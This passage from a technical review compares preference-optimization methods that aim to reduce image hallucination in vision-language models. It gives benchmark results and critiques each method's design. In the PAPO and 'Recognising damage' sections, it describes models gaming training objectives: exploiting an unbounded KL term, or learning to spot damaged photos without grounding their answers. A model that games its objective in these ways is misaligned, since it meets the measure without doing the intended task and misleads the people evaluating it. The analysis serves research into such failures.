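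Deng and colleagues also argue that the altered images in earlier work let models take shortcuts. A generated or retrieved picture differs from the original in style, lighting and background, so a model can use those differences to identify a mismatched response without checking the detail in question. They instead used an image editor to change one thing, such as an object's colour, and rewrote the response to match. Their 19,453 edited images averaged 94.7 on CLIP's scale of similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for generated images. The edited pairs were harder for the models to learn, which fits the argument.

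Deng and colleagues trained two models newer than LLaVA-1.5. IC-VCO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's average over five benchmarks from 59.1 to 63.4, compared with 60.4 for DPO, 62.0 for mDPO and 62.1 for a variant of SymMPO, all trained on the edited data. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average from 62.5 to 66.8, and the other three methods scored 66.1 or 66.2. IC-VCO made both models worse at AMBER's questions about relations between objects. Deng and colleagues point out that only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

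They also tried to measure the harm done by the leftover term. A version trained only on image comparisons scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO with generated images and 0.56 points below it with edited ones. This doesn't isolate the term's effect, because one loss compares images and the other compares responses. The mismatch may do some harm, but it clearly didn't prevent mDPO, which leaves out the same term but keeps the ordinary loss, from beating DPO in all four of their comparisons.

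In the ablation on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, removing the anchor lowered the average from 63.4 to 61.2, the largest effect of any part. In the OViP experiments on LLaVA-1.5, however, the anchor increased hallucinations and weakened general ability.

### Masked, erased, edited and generated images

The remaining methods differ mostly in how they alter the image. PEA-DPO, from Feng and colleagues, compares each photo with the copy described earlier, which has 9 percent of the picture masked. The method reached an AMBER CHAIR score of 1.9 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the image comparison contributed little, since the score was already down to 2.5 with the response comparison alone. Some other alterations gave worse scores than leaving out the image comparison, with 2.8 for masking random blocks and 2.6 for rotating the photo.

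*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes one input that shows the photo with an enlarged crop of the region that receives the most attention from the model, and another in which that region is partly erased. A calibration loss rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher probability with the first input than with the second. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, P²-DPO lowered the AMBER CHAIR score from 5.4 to 3.9, compared with 4.2 for DPO on RLHF-V data.

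Another part of P²-DPO does nearly the opposite. The model sees a noisy photo and learns to prefer the response it wrote for the clean photo over the one it wrote for the noisy one. This makes its answers depend less on the quality of the image. It helped LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, where the F1 score under moderate noise was over 4 points higher than the base model's. But if the noise has destroyed a detail, the model can only learn to guess it.

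Image-DPO blurs, pixelates or edits the image. For training data, Luo and colleagues had the model propose new images and write questions about them, then used image generators to make the images. Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ViLP by 4.5 points, to 34.2 percent. To check whether training on corrupted images explained the gain, they ran ordinary DPO on images corrupted in the same ways, and it reached only 31.0 percent. The difference is about 19 of 600 images, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

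OViP builds its altered images from the model's current mistakes. During training, the model samples 16 responses to a photo, a language model grades them against a reference answer, and an image generator draws what a bad response describes. For example, if the bad response mentions a fork that isn't in the photo, the altered image contains one. The image loss also includes two terms for the response without any image, but they cancel because the paper weights them equally, which leaves mDPO's conditional loss.

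OViP raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER F1 score from 65.0 to 66.7 and its coverage from 50.0 to 51.1 percent. Much of this gain may come from training on fresh responses, since a reinforcement-learning method without an image loss reached an F1 of 66.6 after two passes through the data. But in a separate ablation, removing the image loss lowered OViP's F1 from 65.4 to 63.6, so the comparison between images seems to help too.

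Noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO), a 2025 method, uses altered inputs only to generate the rejected responses. It weakens either the image or the text so that the model relies too heavily on the other. The "noise" is unreliable preference pairs, and a modified DPO loss reduces their influence. Since NaPO still compares two responses to the same image, the model could learn to identify the preferred one from the wording of the responses alone.

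### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), also from 2025, applies the idea to RL with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question about an image, and training then compares the probabilities of the same answer under the full image and under a copy with random patches masked. Alongside the reward for a correct answer, the objective includes

$$\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m_{\text{mask}})\big)$$

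where γ sets the strength of the term. This is the KL measure of image reliance with a masked image standing in for no image. PAPO therefore trains directly on a quantity that researchers otherwise use as a test.

The KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows whenever the two sets of probabilities move apart, even if the answer doesn't improve. Models trained with PAPO could exploit the term until training collapsed, so PAPO also penalizes randomness in the model's output under both images. The reward for correct answers also helps, because a model that reacts strongly to the mask but answers wrongly doesn't receive it.

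### Recognising damage instead of reading the picture

Preference methods face a similar problem. When one image replaces another, the image term changes by

$$\big[\ell(y_w;m_w,x)-\ell(y_w;m_l,x)\big]-\big[\ell(y_l;m_w,x)-\ell(y_l;m_l,x)\big]$$

and the conditional loss contains only the first bracket. Suppose a model learns to recognise damaged photos and makes every ordinary caption less likely when it sees one. Both brackets then grow by the same amount. The loss falls, but the photo does no more than before to favour the true caption over the false one. The losses that compare $y$ with $y'$ in SymMPO and IC-VCO don't reward this, because lowering both responses equally leaves the margin unchanged.

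PEA-DPO's settings make the problem worse. The final version of its image loss pushes the model until the average log-probability per token is 4.5 higher with the full photo than with the masked one, which would make a typical token about 90 times as likely with the full photo. But hiding 9 percent of a photo is no reason to make words such as "the" or "on" less likely. Because no probability can exceed 1, the model can reach the target only by making a mostly accurate description extremely unlikely when the photo is masked. Feng and colleagues tracked this gap during training, but the loss is designed to widen it, so a wider gap isn't independent evidence of better grounding.

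The worry is realistic, because training the pathology model described earlier on slides with missing tiles did not make it respond more to a different patient's slide.

A better test uses unaltered or skilfully edited pictures that the model has not seen, with answers that change from one picture to the next. Luo and colleagues ran such a test with NaturalBench's paired images. With Image-DPO, the share of questions answered correctly for both images rose from 37.7 to 39.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 39.6 to 42.7 percent for the 13B version, and from 44.6 to 46.5 percent for Cambrian-8B. These gains are small, but all three models improved on images unlike the blurred and pixelated ones in training.

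Three of the other studies used HallusionBench. The most relevant score is the share of questions that a model gets right for every version of the figure:

| Study and model | Base | DPO | mDPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| IC-VCO, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | 25.9% | 30.1% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
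| IC-VCO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| P²-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.9% | 16.7% | – | 26.4% |
| P²-DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9% | 35.0% | – | 36.7% |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the studies reported very different scores for the same LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ordinary DPO improved on the base model in every row, which counts against the view that DPO teaches models to ignore images. However, a model can also raise this score by answering "yes" less often, so the improvement may not mean a larger image term. The methods that compare images added little to DPO in most rows, and mDPO did worse than DPO in three of four rows.

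P²-DPO's result on LLaVA-1.5-7B is the exception, but P²-DPO also used different training data from DPO. It still scored 23.6 percent without the calibration loss, so most of its advantage came from something other than that loss.

The choice of pairs sometimes mattered more than the objective. When Deng and colleagues replaced generated images with edited ones, LLaVA-OneVision trained with ordinary DPO rose from 31.7 to 37.9 percent on this score. No two of the objectives they trained on the edited data differed by that much.

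None of these studies compares hallucination rates at equal recall. The mDPO, PEA-DPO and OViP papers do report coverage, and OViP's F1 score penalises omissions. Feng and colleagues argue that PEA-DPO's gains don't come from saying less, because its recall on Object HalBench was 52.3 percent, close to DAMA's 54.5 percent and well above OPA-DPO's 43.3 percent. But DAMA and OPA-DPO are also preference-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether PEA-DPO reduced recall relative to the base model. The SymMPO, IC-VCO and P²-DPO papers report no coverage for captions, and Luo and colleagues report CHAIR scores without recall.

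Existing tests could fill these gaps. One could train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same pairs with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO, then run Lee's image-swap test and draw a stopping curve for the base model. If mDPO had mainly taught the model to recognise damaged photos, the mDPO model's image-dependence score would stay near the DPO model's when the swap used another intact photo. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The newest models tuned in these preference studies are from the Qwen2.5-VL family.
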